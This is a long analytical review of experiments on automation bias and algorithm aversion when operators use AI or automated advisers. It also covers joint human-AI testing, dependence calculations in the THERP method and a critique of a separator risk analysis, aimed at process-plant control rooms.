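It might seem that a dose of distrust would cure automation bias, but distrust has a price. In the previous section's example of 1,000 decisions, only the operator was right in 45, only the adviser in 95, and neither in 5. Let $a$ be the share of the 45 in which the operator gives in to wrong advice, and $b$ the share of the 95 in which the operator rejects right advice. The total number of mistakes is

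$$M = 5 + 45a + 95b$$

Suppose the operator gives in to wrong advice 60% of the time ($a$) and rejects right advice 20% of the time ($b$), which makes 51 mistakes. The plant then runs a campaign against trusting the software, and $a$ falls to 20% while $b$ rises to 60%. Commission errors fall from 27 to 9, but total mistakes rise to 71. If the campaign had reduced $a$ without affecting $b$, the total would have been 33.

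A remedy therefore has to help the operator tell the 45 cases from the 95. Over-reliance often comes from not looking at the evidence, so the remedy is to get the operator to look at it. An operator with algorithm aversion may have looked at all the evidence and still distrust the software. More checking won't remove that distrust, but a record of when the software has been right might.

### The AutoCAMS experiments

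Some of the laboratory studies that most resemble work in a plant control room use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. They date from 2008 to 2012 and used conventional automation rather than AI. Five subsystems automatically control conditions such as oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide until a valve blocks or a sensor fails. A diagnostic aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which stay visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they have to log a reading every minute and respond to a signal that appears at random.

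*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* reports the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, who recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow instructions. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during practice. In the test, the aid diagnosed most of the 14 faults correctly, but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

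When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second miss, presumably because everyone had by then seen the aid miss a fault.

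The practice had no effect on commission errors. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the rate was nearly the same in both groups. Students who had the practice had learned to watch for faults that the aid missed, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent.

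Students who caught the false diagnosis had checked the aid more thoroughly on the first nine faults, looking at 89% of the readings needed to verify it, compared with 49% for students who accepted the false diagnosis. Yet a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey investigated that puzzle with 88 engineering students. The students first had to pass a test in diagnosing faults without help. Each then worked with the aid until it gave a false diagnosis, after either five or twenty correct ones. Half had also been given a false diagnosis at the start of the session.

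| | False diagnosis after 5 correct ones | False diagnosis after 20 correct ones | Total who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single bad experience had a larger effect than fifteen extra good ones. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase the errors.

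As soon as each student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who followed the aid, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seem to have clicked through the readings without taking them in. The fifth apparently saw that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. Very few of these errors, then, fit the popular picture of automation bias, in which a person weighs the evidence and sides with the machine.

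The overall rate of commission errors was 13% in this experiment and 74% in the earlier one, although both used the same kind of task and students from the same university. The skills test may explain part of the difference. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report a similar range for their group's previous studies. Neither 13% nor 74% can be taken as the rate at which plant operators follow bad advice.

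It is also unclear whether an adviser is safer if it names the fault and leaves the response to the operator. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment on aircraft icing in which pilots whose aid was wrong did worse than pilots with no aid, and worse still when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the ice. But in their own experiment, with 56 students, automation bias appeared regardless of how much of the work the aid did.

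### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task they do professionally. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI's estimates came from a real model, which was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

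With AI advice, the typical error in the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also examined a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for one type of DNA test. In 29 of the 560 aided estimates, the AI helped an expert reach the right side of the threshold. In 38, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side followed the AI to the wrong side.

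The AI improved the estimates but slightly worsened the decisions that depended on them. This can happen because moving an estimate halfway towards the AI's corrects many large errors, while even a small move near the threshold can reverse the decision. Alarm and trip limits are also thresholds, so AI advice that makes an operator's estimates of the oil level more accurate on average could still make them miss more high levels.

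Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the 7% may include estimates that the experts would have changed on any second look, regardless of the AI's advice. The 7% is also a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong recommendations must be higher.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each expert's final estimate from their earlier estimate and the AI's. The expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were closer, at 0.50 and 0.48. There were 19 cases of automation bias both with and without the time limit, but the errors in those cases were larger with it, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

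More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Those with over fifteen years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because seeing a number close to their own reassured them. A supervisor should not take an operator's confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis as a sign that they have checked it.

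### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that military training reduces automation bias. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample had all attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

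The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

Training is only one possible explanation for the difference between the groups. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar. The groups also differed in skill. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but randomly assigning people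 to training would give much stronger evidence.

The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected right advice equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures look wrong, because the researchers describe selecting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is about what one would expect if they had counted all of them. Only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds can have had right advice, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected it nearly 90% of the time. More likely, many cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence about automation bias but almost no evidence about algorithm aversion.

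### From the laboratory to the control room

Automation bias may be partly a product of experiments in which participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI that explains its recommendations, and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unrelated to their jobs. In three, experts did tasks that matched their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. (These add up to ten, so the survey seems to have counted one study twice.) All four studies without evidence of automation bias used experts on tasks that matched their work.

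This is a fair warning against applying results from paid volunteers to people who could be hurt by a mistake. But a handful of studies can't separate the effects of motivation, knowledge and task difficulty. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than diagnosing the present. Experts can also be biased. The pathologists were doing a routine part of their job, and the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices.

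Operators differ from the students in AutoCAMS in ways that could make them either less or more prone to bias. They know their plant, have to live with the result, and can walk outside and listen to a pump. However, the review finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in a control room during an upset. Operators also work 12-hour shifts rather than two-hour sessions. An adviser might work properly for months between failures, and an experiment with twenty correct diagnoses in an afternoon can't show how that affects an operator.

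The percentages therefore don't carry over, but some of the mechanisms probably do. People who open a reading without taking it in don't obviously lack motivation or knowledge; the students had passed a test on those same faults.

### Causes in the user, the design and the organisation

The experiments look for bias in the individual. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, also look for it in the equipment and the employer. (Lauren Kahn worked on the cadet study too.)

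Their example of a cause of bias that lies with the user is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. In the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Drivers often learn what such a system can do by using it, so a few smooth journeys lead them to overestimate it. An operator who starts using an AI adviser during a quiet month could overestimate it in the same way.

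A badly designed display can mislead even highly trained people. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, despite a stall warning, did not recognise the stall because so many other alerts came at once. Control-room operators could likewise miss an AI adviser's one important message if it arrives during an alarm flood.

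The US Army's Patriot air-defence system ran in automatic mode by default, and critics said its crews trained by rote. In 2003 it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. The Army had taught its operators to react quickly and trust the system. A plant teaches its operators much the same habits if it makes "accept" the default button and asks them to justify only their refusals.

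The Navy's AEGIS system leaves more to its crew, which led to a different disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to the brief, AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The cadet study classes this as algorithm aversion. But in the brief's account, the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which is different from distrusting it. Confirmation bias is at least as good an explanation, because the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of an attack.

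The researchers picked these accidents because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them which arrangement is safer overall. They do show that a plant's procedures can cause over-reliance or under-reliance, whatever the temperament of its operators.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have operators record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before forming a view. In several of the studies they reviewed, people who formed a view first and then used the AI to test it relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions.

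Asking operators to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice would take 36 minutes of every shift, at 30 seconds for each of 72 alarms, and on a fast-filling vessel the delay could be dangerous. It could also replace one bias with another, because people who have committed to a diagnosis have a reason to defend it. A plant could limit both drawbacks by using the method only for slow problems with several plausible causes, and by asking for a provisional ranking of causes instead of a single answer.

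### Prompts that force a check

Another approach is to make the operator look at the evidence before the software accepts a "yes". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs promoting independent verification work best against automation bias.

In the second AutoCAMS experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the relevant readings, so a prompt that only required a click would have let all five proceed. Asking the operator to type in the gauge reading would be better, because they would have to read it and the software could compare it with the transmitter's value. But in the experiment on checking emissions figures, people who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions. A plant should therefore require the same entry whether the operator accepts or rejects the advice, so that rejecting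 it takes no extra work.

Reminders without a real check seem less effective. After an investigation of nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and made its alerts more prominent through a software update. Four months later, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate.

### Displayed uncertainty

If AI advice came with a confidence level, operators could save their scepticism for the doubtful cases. The cadet experiment tested a crude version of this by describing each source of advice as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

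The label gave the cadets no useful guidance, because the advice was right half the time whichever label it had. Cadets who ignored the "untested" source rejected good advice along with the bad, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The result shows that trained people act on a statement of confidence, which helps only if the statement is accurate. About 80% of the diagnoses that an adviser marks as 80% certain should turn out to be right.

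*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a normally reliable AI system may keep making confident predictions when it is given unfamiliar data. For example, if the level transmitter on an oil separator had drifted, the AI adviser could wrongly report with 99% confidence that the oil level was too high.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the operator see where the AI went wrong, but the results in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey are mixed. Some studies found that showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it for longer and feel better informed, while others found only a heavier mental workload. One study found that describing the model's training and known weaknesses reduced automation bias, but others found that such general information had no effect. People given too much to read tend either to accept everything or to stop using the system.

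The pathologists also saw explanations. The display marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed typical examples behind its reasoning, but the pathologists still overturned 38 correct judgements. No group worked without explanations, so there is no way to tell whether the explanations reduced that number.

The most useful explanation for an operator may be a short one that includes the source of the reading. If the message is "High level, based only on transmitter LT-101A", the operator knows which instrument to doubt and what to compare it with, whereas "High level, probably a blocked outlet" gives them nothing to test.

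### Practice with a failing adviser

The best-measured remedy in the AutoCAMS work is letting people see the aid fail. One false diagnosis early in the session reduced the share of students who followed a later false diagnosis from 20% to 5%. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer.

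This seems to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". All the students had been told to cross-check the aid, but many still followed it when it was wrong. Experience was more effective than instruction, though two of the 44 students who had that experience still made this mistake.

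The drawback was that trust in the aid recovered slowly after the early failure, and even after fifteen correct diagnoses it had not reached the level in the other group. If operators carried that distrust over to good advice, $b$ in the earlier formula would rise and could cancel the benefit. A simulator course should therefore include cases in which the adviser is right and the operator's first instinct is wrong. It also needs both missed faults and false diagnoses, since practice with one did not help with the other. Reichenbach and colleagues tested the effect within a single session, so their results don't show how long it lasts. A plant would have to retest its operators after several months to know when they need a refresher.

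### Accountability

If low stakes encourage automation bias, making operators answerable for their decisions should reduce it. The contrast between online workers and experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey is consistent with this, although the experts' greater knowledge may also explain the difference. The CSET cases offer less support. American drivers usually bear the responsibility for a crash, but some were still distracted by a screen. Navy training placed responsibility firmly on the AEGIS crews, but one crew still shot down an airliner.

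How operators treat the advice depends heavily on what they have to answer for. The cadet study cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. An operator who overrides the adviser and shuts down the plant has visibly acted, while one who accepts its advice can say that they followed the system. If managers investigate only the overrides, operators will learn to accept the advice. If managers also reviewed a sample of acceptances and asked what the operator looked at before deciding, operators would be accountable for the quality of their judgement. These reviews would take engineers' time, but they would also catch some of the wrong approvals before the adviser was retrained on them.

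## How well operator and AI perform together

Training, prompts and reviews may improve how an operator handles advice, but plant managers still need to find out whether the operator and the AI adviser together miss fewer dangers than either would alone. Testing each separately can't show this, because the advice changes what the operator looks at and the operator decides whether to act on it. Experiments that test the two together give very different results depending on whether some of the advice is wrong.

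### A simulated formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in conditions close to those in a real control room. (It is separate from the factory camera study by Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari.) In sessions of 15 to 18 minutes, 47 chemical engineering graduate students had to deal with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant.

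All the students had diagrams of the process, a list of alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had a box showing suggestions from two AI models. The first, built from experts' knowledge of the plant's physics, predicted the fault and named its cause, even before an alarm sounded. The second, trained by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), gave the exact value to set. A button blinked whenever the suggestion changed, and students pressed it to accept the suggestion.

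Two of the faults affected the pressure in a tank. In one, the automatic control failed and the student had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the other, the main nitrogen supply failed and the student had to slow a pump while a backup supply started. In the third, harder fault, a temperature controller failed and adjusting the cooling water did not help. The student had to keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms while a field operator worked on the problem.

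Students with the AI reacted sooner and recovered the plant faster than those without it. They had fewer alarms, opened fewer diagrams and reported a lower workload. Their settings were also closer to those in the operating manual. Yet the final consequences, which ranged from a safe plant to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

The third fault may help explain why. During the alarm flood, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. The AI's recommended cooling value kept rising and falling, which suits a machine that can adjust a valve every second but not a person with twenty alarms to read. Abbas and colleagues conclude that in such conditions a plant should either automate the response or leave it to people, and that future advice should allow for the time people take to respond. At the separator, a valve setting that works tolerably well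 for five minutes might be more useful than a perfect one that changes every ten seconds.

The AI's effect on the students' situation awareness is less clear. The paper's abstract and conclusion report an increase, but its discussion and group comparison report a decrease. The decrease came from two questionnaires that are hard to interpret. One, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is usually scored as understanding minus the difference between the demands on a person's attention and the attention they can supply. The formula printed in the paper omits understanding, leaving only demand minus supply. If the researchers used that formula, a low score could simply mean that the task was less demanding. Scores on the other questionnaire rose with the number of alarms and with workload, which is odd for a measure of awareness.

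The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. It reports 23 students without AI and 25 with it, but a graph caption gives 23 for the AI group. The paper compares the groups in a plot of rescaled scores, and the significant results it lists are correlations between measures, not differences between the groups. It's therefore hard to say how much faster or more accurate the AI group was, or how far chance could explain the difference.

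Abbas and colleagues also treated the AI's suggestions as optimal throughout. Students who strayed from them did worse, as expected if the suggestions were good. The experiment shows that good advice can speed up a response, but not what happens when the advice is bad.

Abbas and colleagues also trained a model on the plant's readings, alarms and screen activity to predict which students would fail during the alarm flood, and report an accuracy of 95.8%. A supervisor could use such predictions to tell when an operator is about to fail as a safety check. But the researchers determined which of the model's three internal states meant "failure" by looking at which students had failed, so the model still needs to be tested on new people.

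### When the advice misleads

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, included bad AI advice in their experiment. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each participant rated their own concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for a stable one.

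Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared three AI tools with no AI. One tool showed the probability of an emergency, another marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, and the third did both. The cases came from real intensive-care records, so the researchers knew how each had turned out.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

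A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured the gap between people's ratings of emergencies and of stable patients. Suppose a nurse without AI rates emergencies 3 points more concerning than stable patients. A 60% gain with AI would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that the nurse rated stable patients 0.6 points more concerning than emergencies.

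Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better on every case. Nurses working alone easily assessed some patients that the algorithm misjudged, but they misjudged those patients too when they saw its misleading predictions. Seeing the predictions removed the advantage that should have let the nurses correct the algorithm's errors.

Marking the relevant data alongside the prediction made no significant difference to performance, even when the marks pointed to evidence against the prediction. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overrode everything else. Shown alone, the marks helped and harmed performance in the same way as the predictions, but less.

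Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how professionals would perform, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. Participants gave their ratings on a screen and could not check the patient in person, whereas an operator who can read a gauge can check the AI's advice against it. The percentages apply only to this task, but the loss of an existing human skill is a serious warning for any plant that relies on the operator to catch the AI's mistakes.

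### Testing people and AI together

An overall average would have hidden the harm from bad advice. The midpoints of the two ranges are a 60% gain in performance from good advice and a 108% loss from bad advice. If those effects are typical, an adviser that gave good advice 95% of the time and bad advice otherwise would improve people's performance by about 52% on average. A manager who saw only that figure might buy the system without knowing that in one case out of 20 its users could no longer tell danger from safety. The average gain would stay above zero until the share of good advice fell to about 64%.

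Morey and colleagues have developed a method, Joint Activity Testing, that distinguishes these cases. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the method requires, at minimum, evaluating people and AI together and across the full range of AI performance. The researchers choose cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, have people work through them with and without its help, and report how people did at each level of AI performance.

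For the separator, the cases with good advice could include a blocked outlet that the adviser diagnoses correctly. In a case with partly right advice, it might name the right fault but recommend the wrong valve setting. The cases with bad advice should include the drifted transmitter, where the wrong advice looks reasonable and every reading on the screen supports it. Some operators would work on each case with the adviser and others without it, because an operator who has already diagnosed a fault can't approach it fresh a second time.

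If the results showed that operators catch 90% of the bad cases alone but only 40% with the adviser, the plant would know it had a problem, even if the adviser's overall accuracy was excellent. It could then change the display or the training and run the bad cases again.

The researchers acknowledge in AI Frontiers that joint tests need expertise and planning, and are slower and more expensive than automatic tests of an algorithm. They are working on software and a simplified guide. Most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University, so the nursing study is unusually large. The researchers also invented the method they recommend, though their argument for it can be judged on its merits.

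They warn against simply fixing each fault that a test uncovers, because no set of tests covers everything that can happen and a fix can create new faults. They would rather help people to recognise and recover from AI mistakes that nobody predicted. One of their design principles is that a machine should show people how its model of the world is wrong, even when it cannot detect the error. At the separator, this could be as simple as putting the gauge reading next to the transmitter's.

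### A recommender that is right 60% of the time

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether people detect bad advice more often if they first see the conditions behind it. Online participants decided whether a spacecraft should try to land on Mars. In one phase, 90 people worked with an "AI" that was always right, and in the other, 90 people worked with one that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather.

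A third of the participants saw no information about the satellites, the weather or the angle of entry. Another third saw this information, and the rest saw it and answered questions about it. Everyone then examined six charts of the proposed landing, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

When the AI was always right, the initial judgements of people who had seen the conditions matched its recommendation 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people who had not seen them. After seeing the recommendation, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time, so an accurate AI made up for the missing information.

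When the AI was unreliable, people who knew more about the conditions accepted less of its bad advice. A difference between the groups this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But even people who had seen the weather, answered questions about it and committed to a first decision still ended up agreeing with about 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations, when ideally they would have rejected them all.

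If people accepted nearly all the AI's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, roughly 84% of their final decisions were correct (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60), compared with 60% for the AI alone. However, the people in the first phase who had seen the conditions were already right 80% to 95% of the time before the AI gave its recommendation, so the pair may have done no better than people would have done alone.

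The experiment also favoured the extra information, because the AI failed in certain weather and participants who were not shown the conditions could not see the weather. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them, and that they could not measure situation awareness in every group. At a plant, showing the operator more data helps only if some of it comes from a source that does not share the AI's error. More screens fed by the same drifted transmitter would make the wrong diagnosis look better supported. Participants who got more information also reported more effort and mental demand, which an operator may not be able to manage during an upset.

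### Better than people alone, worse than the best of the two

The Mars experiment raises a question that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied on a much larger scale in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and the results were better for tasks that involved creating something.

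When people outperformed the AI to begin with, adding the AI tended to help, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

The invented operator in the previous section shows how this can happen. Working alone, the operator would have made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the adviser would have made 50. With the adviser's help, the operator made 51, about half as many as without it but one more than the adviser alone.

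This is a real objection to the claim that augmentation combines the strengths of both sides, but it does not yet justify removing the operator from a plant. The experiments cover many kinds of task, and an average can't show how an operator and AI together handle the rare fault that causes a disaster. The AI systems tested are also several years old, but a more capable AI would not necessarily improve the pair's relative performance, since the losses arose where the AI was already better than the human.

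### What a human check adds

The value of a human check depends less on how often the operator is wrong than on whether the operator and the AI miss the same dangers. Suppose the AI misses 5% of dangers and the operator misses 10%, and that the plant responds if either of them notices. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 0.5% of dangers, so the operator catches 90% of those the AI misses. If the operator tends to miss the same dangers as the AI, that share is smaller.

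Nuclear engineers have a set of equations for a similar problem. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which dates from 1983, estimates how likely someone is to fail at a task when they have just failed at a related one. Let $N$ be the usual chance of failing at the second task. After a failure at the first, the chance becomes

$$P = \frac{1 + kN}{k + 1}$$

where $k$ is 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate and 1 for high. With no dependence the chance stays at $N$, and with complete dependence it is 1. Analysts choose the level by judgement, looking at how closely the tasks are connected in time, place and people.

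If the AI's miss takes the place of the first failure and $N$ is the operator's 10%, the results are as follows:

| Dependence | Chance that the operator misses what the AI missed | Dangers that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 23% | 1.1% |
| High | 55% | 2.75% |
| Complete | 100% | 5% |

At moderate dependence, the operator catches more than three-quarters of the dangers the AI misses. At high dependence the operator catches less than half of them, and at complete dependence, none. The word "moderate" is a little misleading. In this example it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between the operator's misses and the AI's, but that more than doubles the number of dangers that get past both.

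THERP's equations were made for human tasks, so the table isn't a measurement of how operators and AI perform together. The equations can even give an impossible result for such a pair. If the operator's miss comes first and the AI's second, high dependence gives a joint miss rate of 0.10 × (1 + 0.05) / 2, or 5.25%. But the AI misses only 5% of dangers in total, and the two can't jointly miss more than that.

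In the first AutoCAMS study, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning failed to catch the aid's first miss, compared with 18% of those who had practised with a failing aid. If an AI missed 5% of dangers, the operator and AI together would miss 4% at the first rate and 0.9% at the second. The groups were small, so these figures are only an illustration. They suggest that a plant should measure how often its operators catch dangers the AI has missed, because the operators' overall accuracy does not show this.

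The table also assumes that the operator acts on every correct warning from the AI. Suppose instead that the operator dismisses 20% of the AI's correct warnings about dangers they had not noticed themselves. In 1,000 dangers with no dependence, the AI would detect 95 that the operator missed. Dismissing 20% of those warnings would add 19 missed dangers to the five that both miss, for a total of 24. With complete dependence, the total would be 60, ten more than if the AI had acted alone. A human check can therefore increase the risk if the operator repeats the AI's misses and overrules some of its correct warnings.

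### A shared sensor fault

So far the dependence has come from the operator's judgement. It can also come from the equipment, as when the AI and the operator's screen rely on the same transmitter. Suppose that the transmitter is stuck at a normal reading in a share $s$ of dangers and hides them from both parties. In the rest, both miss a share $q$. Overall they miss

$$M = s + (1 - s)\,q$$

If $s$ is 1% and $q$ is 0.5%, the total is about 1.5%, three times the figure without the sensor fault. Most missed dangers then come from the sensor fault, which neither the operator nor the AI could have seen on the screen, however alert or accurate they were.

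Halving the AI's misses at this plant from 5% to 2.5% would halve $q$ but reduce the total only from 1.5% to about 1.25%. An operator who always read a separate gauge, and noticed the danger there 90% of the time, would bring the total down to about 0.6%. If the operator read the gauge only half the time, the total would be about 1.05%, still lower than with the improved AI.

Moderate dependence and a shared sensor can occur together. When they do and $q$ is 1.1%, the total rises to about 2.1%, more than four times the figure for an independent pair.

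### One protection layer or two

An AI adviser is hardly ever independent of the operator it advises, so the pair can rarely be counted as two protection layers. Multiplying the operator's usual 1 in 10 chance of failure by the AI's 1 in 20 gives 1 in 200, but that figure is valid only if the two fail independently.

The adviser may share a transmitter with the alarm, and its silence may reassure an operator who would otherwise have checked. The adviser also can't close a valve, so a correct recommendation achieves nothing if the operator is away from the desk or overwhelmed by alarms. Suppose the operator fails to act in 3% of dangers for such reasons, and that neither party notices 0.5% of the rest. The pair then fails in about 3.5% of dangers, or 1 in 29. A claimed failure rate of 1 in 200 would overstate the protection almost sevenfold.

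It is safer to treat the operator and the adviser as one layer, "operator response with AI support", and to keep the usual failure probability of 1 in 10 unless joint tests justify a lower one. Showing with 95% confidence that the pair fails no more than 1 time in 10 would take 29 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails no more than 1 time in 100 would take 299. Repeating the tests on a few skilled operators would not be enough, because that would measure only their performance, not the control room's.

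An AI system could count as a second layer of protection if it had its own sensor and its own means of shutting the plant down, and if the operator's mistakes could not disable it. It would then be an automatic safeguard rather than an adviser.

### Wen's separator analysis

The layers in Wen's analysis of the overpressured separator have a similar problem. Two of the four failure probabilities behind Wen's figure of one accident in ten million are for human actions: the operator's response to an alarm and the manual shutdown. In many control rooms the same person would do both. An operator who has misunderstood the alarm is unlikely to recognise a minute later that the plant needs to shut down.

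THERP's equations were designed for cases like this one, where both tasks are human. With moderate dependence, the chance that the manual shutdown fails rises from 1% to about 15%, and the accident probability rises from 0.1 to 1.5 in a million. With high dependence, the accident probability rises to about five in a million, fifty times the original, even though every individual failure probability is unchanged.

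The range from Wen's Bayesian network starts a little higher, at 7.6 in a million. The network covers ten types of technical failure, such as a failed sensor or a lost power supply, and 15 influences on human error, such as noise, fatigue and time pressure. Wen ran it once with the lowest plausible probabilities and once with the highest:

| Outcome | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97.0% | 96.3% |
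| Near miss (the control system fails) | 2.35% | 3.17% |
| Mishap (the safety instrumented system acts) | 0.32% | 0.39% |
| Incident (a manual shutdown succeeds) | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| Accident (the manual shutdown fails) | 0.0008% | 0.011% |

Near misses are by far the most common unsafe outcome. Wen concludes that plants should stop trouble early, by improving the control system and the operator's response to it. The last two rows, however, point to the manual shutdown, which is the last human step. It fails about 0.3% of the time it is needed in the best case and about 8.5% in the worst. The accident probability is fourteen times as high in the worst case, and the whole increase comes from this step.

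Fewer events reach the manual shutdown in the worst case (0.13%) than in the best (0.29%), which is hard to explain. Every failure in the network is at least as likely in the worst case, where the equipment is worse and the operators are more tired, so more events should reach this last safeguard.

Some of the connections between causes are also based on judgement, and they can be extreme. In the one example Wen prints, noise alone leads to human error in 2.1% of cases and heat alone in 10%, but noise and heat together make an error certain. If the two acted independently, the probability of error with both present would be about 12%. A network with many connections like this could produce a high accident probability for reasons that have little to do with real control rooms.

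Wen mistakenly lists each component's probability of surviving the year as its probability of failing within the year. Wen's comparison with an earlier analysis that counted only automatic equipment relies on these figures, so its apparent support for keeping the operator is unreliable.

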